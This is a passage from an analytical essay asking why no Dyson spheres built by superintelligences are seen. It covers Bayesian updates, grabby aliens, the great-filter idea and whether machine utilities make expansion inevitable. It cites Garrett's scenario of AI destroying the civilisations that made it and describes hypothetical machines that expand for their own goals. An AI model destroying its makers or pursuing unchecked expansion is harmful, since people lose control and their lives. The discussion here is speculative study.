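If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, the result is 0.45 / 0.95, or 0.47, so the search has hardly changed the probability. If *q* is 0.9 instead, the result is 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09, so the search counts heavily against the argument.

Nobody knows *q*, so the search should also change our estimate of it. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of whether superintelligences build spheres. This gives four possibilities, each with a probability of 25% before the search.

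| Possibility | Before | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probably none nearby, and they build spheres | 25% | 30% |
| Probably some nearby, and they build spheres | 25% | 3% |
| Probably none nearby, and they don't build spheres | 25% | 33% |
| Probably some nearby, and they don't build spheres | 25% | 33% |

The probability that superintelligences build spheres falls from 50% to 33%, and the probability that *q* is 0.9 falls from 50% to 37%. The search nearly rules out only the case in which superintelligences are common and build visible spheres. Anyone who thinks alien superintelligences are common should therefore doubt the Dyson-sphere argument much more than someone who thinks we are alone.

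A search that could miss spheres lowers the probability less. If it had only an even chance of noticing one, the probability would fall only to 0.35, even with *q* at 0.9. A search could miss even a machine that uses a great deal of energy. Curtis and colleagues suggest that one near a giant black hole could hide by beaming its waste heat out of the plane of its galaxy, along the black hole's natural jets. A machine would also produce little waste heat if it had finished taking its star apart and storing the gas for later, or if it had gone dormant to wait for a colder universe.

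### Few of them, or far away

The simplest explanation is that life or intelligence is rare, so there are hardly any superintelligences to see. This explanation doesn't require superintelligences to behave in any particular way. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the paradox comes largely from multiplying best guesses and ignoring how uncertain they are.

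Suppose the Galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and the chance that a civilisation arises on any one of them is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10²⁰. The expected number of civilisations is then 5,000, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because there is a 50% chance that the smaller figure is right and there are almost certainly none. We know too little about how life begins to rule out a range this wide. Finding life on Mars that had started independently would be evidence against a very rare origin of life, though intelligence could still be rare.

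Expanding civilisations might also exist but be very far away. Robin Hanson and three colleagues developed this idea in 2021 and called such civilisations *grabby aliens*. They started from how early we seem to have appeared, since the universe is 13.8 billion years old and many stars will shine for trillions of years. If intelligent life needs *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time *t* grows roughly as *tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce it. So most civilisations should appear long after ours, unless expanding civilisations take over every empty planet first.

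Grabby aliens would be hard to see if they spread at almost the speed of light. If some set out from a billion light-years away at 90% of the speed of light, they would arrive only 111 million years after we could first see them.

The speed at which civilisations spread also limits who could observe them. In a universe that isn't expanding, where civilisations start at random places and times and spread at 90% of the speed of light, we could see any that started *t* years ago within *t* light-years of us. But those within 0.9*t* light-years would already have reached us. They make up 0.9³, or 73%, of the visible ones. If they leave no room for new civilisations, nobody would be here to see them. This is an *observer selection effect*, a bias in the evidence that arises because some situations contain no observers. Vallstrom counts the fact that nobody has turned the Solar System into paper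 clips as evidence about what super-AIs are like, but no human could have observed otherwise.

The effect can change the Bayesian calculation. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that one such civilisation arose within view and a 0.1 chance that none did. If we take our own existence as given, the chance of seeing an empty sky if superintelligences build visible spheres rises from 0.1 to 0.29. The probability that they build them then falls from 0.5 to 0.23, instead of to 0.09. But if we count our existence as evidence too, the answer returns to 0.09, because a universe with expanders is less likely to contain us. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

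Hanson's model fits the Dyson-sphere argument well, because it requires only some civilisations to expand and allows quiet ones to far outnumber them. But it assumes, as Ivliev points out, that expanding civilisations are easy to see once they arrive.

### When every one of them has to behave alike

Under other explanations, superintelligences, or the civilisations that might build them, could be common, but something always prevents visible spheres. Even rare exceptions are a problem for these explanations. If *N* superintelligences arose within view and each had an independent chance *b* of building a sphere, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *b*)ᴺ. With 1,000 superintelligences and a 1% chance for each, that is about one in 23,000. The tendency not to build therefore has to be almost universal, or the superintelligences have to share a reason that makes their choices correlated.

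Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that civilisations develop superintelligence before they can settle other planets, and that it destroys them within 100 to 200 years of their starting to use radio. A *great filter* is a step that almost no civilisation gets past. Garrett uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances of planets, life, intelligence and technology. With optimistic values, the Galaxy produces 0.01 radio-using civilisations a year, so only one or two exist at any time if each lasts 100 to 200 years.

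That would explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why we see no Dyson spheres. A superintelligence that had killed its makers would still exist, and Garrett agrees that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. At a rate of 0.01 civilisations a year, 50 million would have arisen in the past five billion years. If only one in a million left behind a machine that expanded, there would have been 50 such machines. So the filter has to destroy the AI as well. Garrett gives one way this could happen, in which AI-controlled weapons start a nuclear war before any superintelligence exists. That, or something equally thorough, would have to happen almost every time.

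Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that AI might instead make civilisations lose interest in expanding. As Ivliev describes it, Popov expects civilisations to hand over their most complex decisions to AI, which would reject large-scale expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. But the pi machine would expand to calculate more digits, and being more rational would only make it better at doing so. Popov's explanation works for AIs that inherit human-like goals and drop the foolish ones, so it can explain the absence of visible Dyson spheres only if nearly every superintelligence is of that kind.

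Ivliev objects that a civilisation could have sensible reasons to send out small probes, such as keeping a backup of itself. Backups are worthwhile whenever

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is here the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation with no backup, *V* is the value it puts on surviving, and *c* is what the probes cost. Since small probes take so little energy, Ivliev doubts that every civilisation would refuse. He expects their expansion to be quiet, with little waste heat, so searches for Dyson spheres would miss it. He suggests looking for small artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits instead.

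The objection to the idea that every civilisation refuses to expand also applies to the idea that every expanding civilisation stays quiet. If civilisations differ so much that some are bound to expand, some are probably bound to do it visibly. Ivliev avoids part of this problem by also claiming that probably no old civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever developed automated industry in space. But then the rarity of civilisations that reach this stage mostly explains why we see no Dyson spheres, and the difficult step comes after the origin of life.

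Vallstrom explains the absence of visible Dyson spheres by arguing that more resources eventually bring hardly any benefit. Vallstrom defines diminishing returns as returns that grow more slowly than every root of the amount used, as a logarithm does. Studies have found that people's satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Vallstrom also argues that evolution favours cooperation and would do so among AIs, so a wealthy super-AI would need a good reason to do anything as disruptive as taking over a galaxy. Vallstrom suggests that *all* super-AIs may be alike in this respect.

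Logarithmic returns don't diminish fast enough to support Vallstrom's conclusion. The logarithmic machine described earlier gains 40.5 units of utility by going from one gigawatt to the Sun's whole output. Going from one star to 100 billion similar ones would add another 25, more than half the first gain, and von Neumann probes would carry out most of the expansion. Such a machine would forgo expansion only if it carried a serious risk or harmed something the machine valued. The city machine, whose utility levels off completely, fits Vallstrom's conclusion much better. The pi machine has no diminishing returns at all, so the explanation works only if selection or training prevents machines like it everywhere.

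A limit on technology is the most promising explanation for why all civilisations would behave alike, because the laws of physics are the same for all of them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) proposes a principle of "radical mundanity", in which the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and all of them stop advancing at a level of technology not enormously above ours. They either can't build Dyson spheres or have no use for so much power. Corbet notes that energy use per person in the United States has been falling since 1979.

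Known physics allows a swarm, however, so the limit would have to be practical, such as factories that can never fully copy themselves without help. Corbet also has to explain why nobody fills the Galaxy with self-copying probes, and calls this possibly the weakest part of the argument. Corbet suggests that civilisations grow bored after meeting a few others much like themselves, and fear what their own probes might turn into. Boredom and fear are much less likely than physics to be the same everywhere. The hypothesis is at least easy to refute because, as Corbet says, one real Dyson sphere would be enough.
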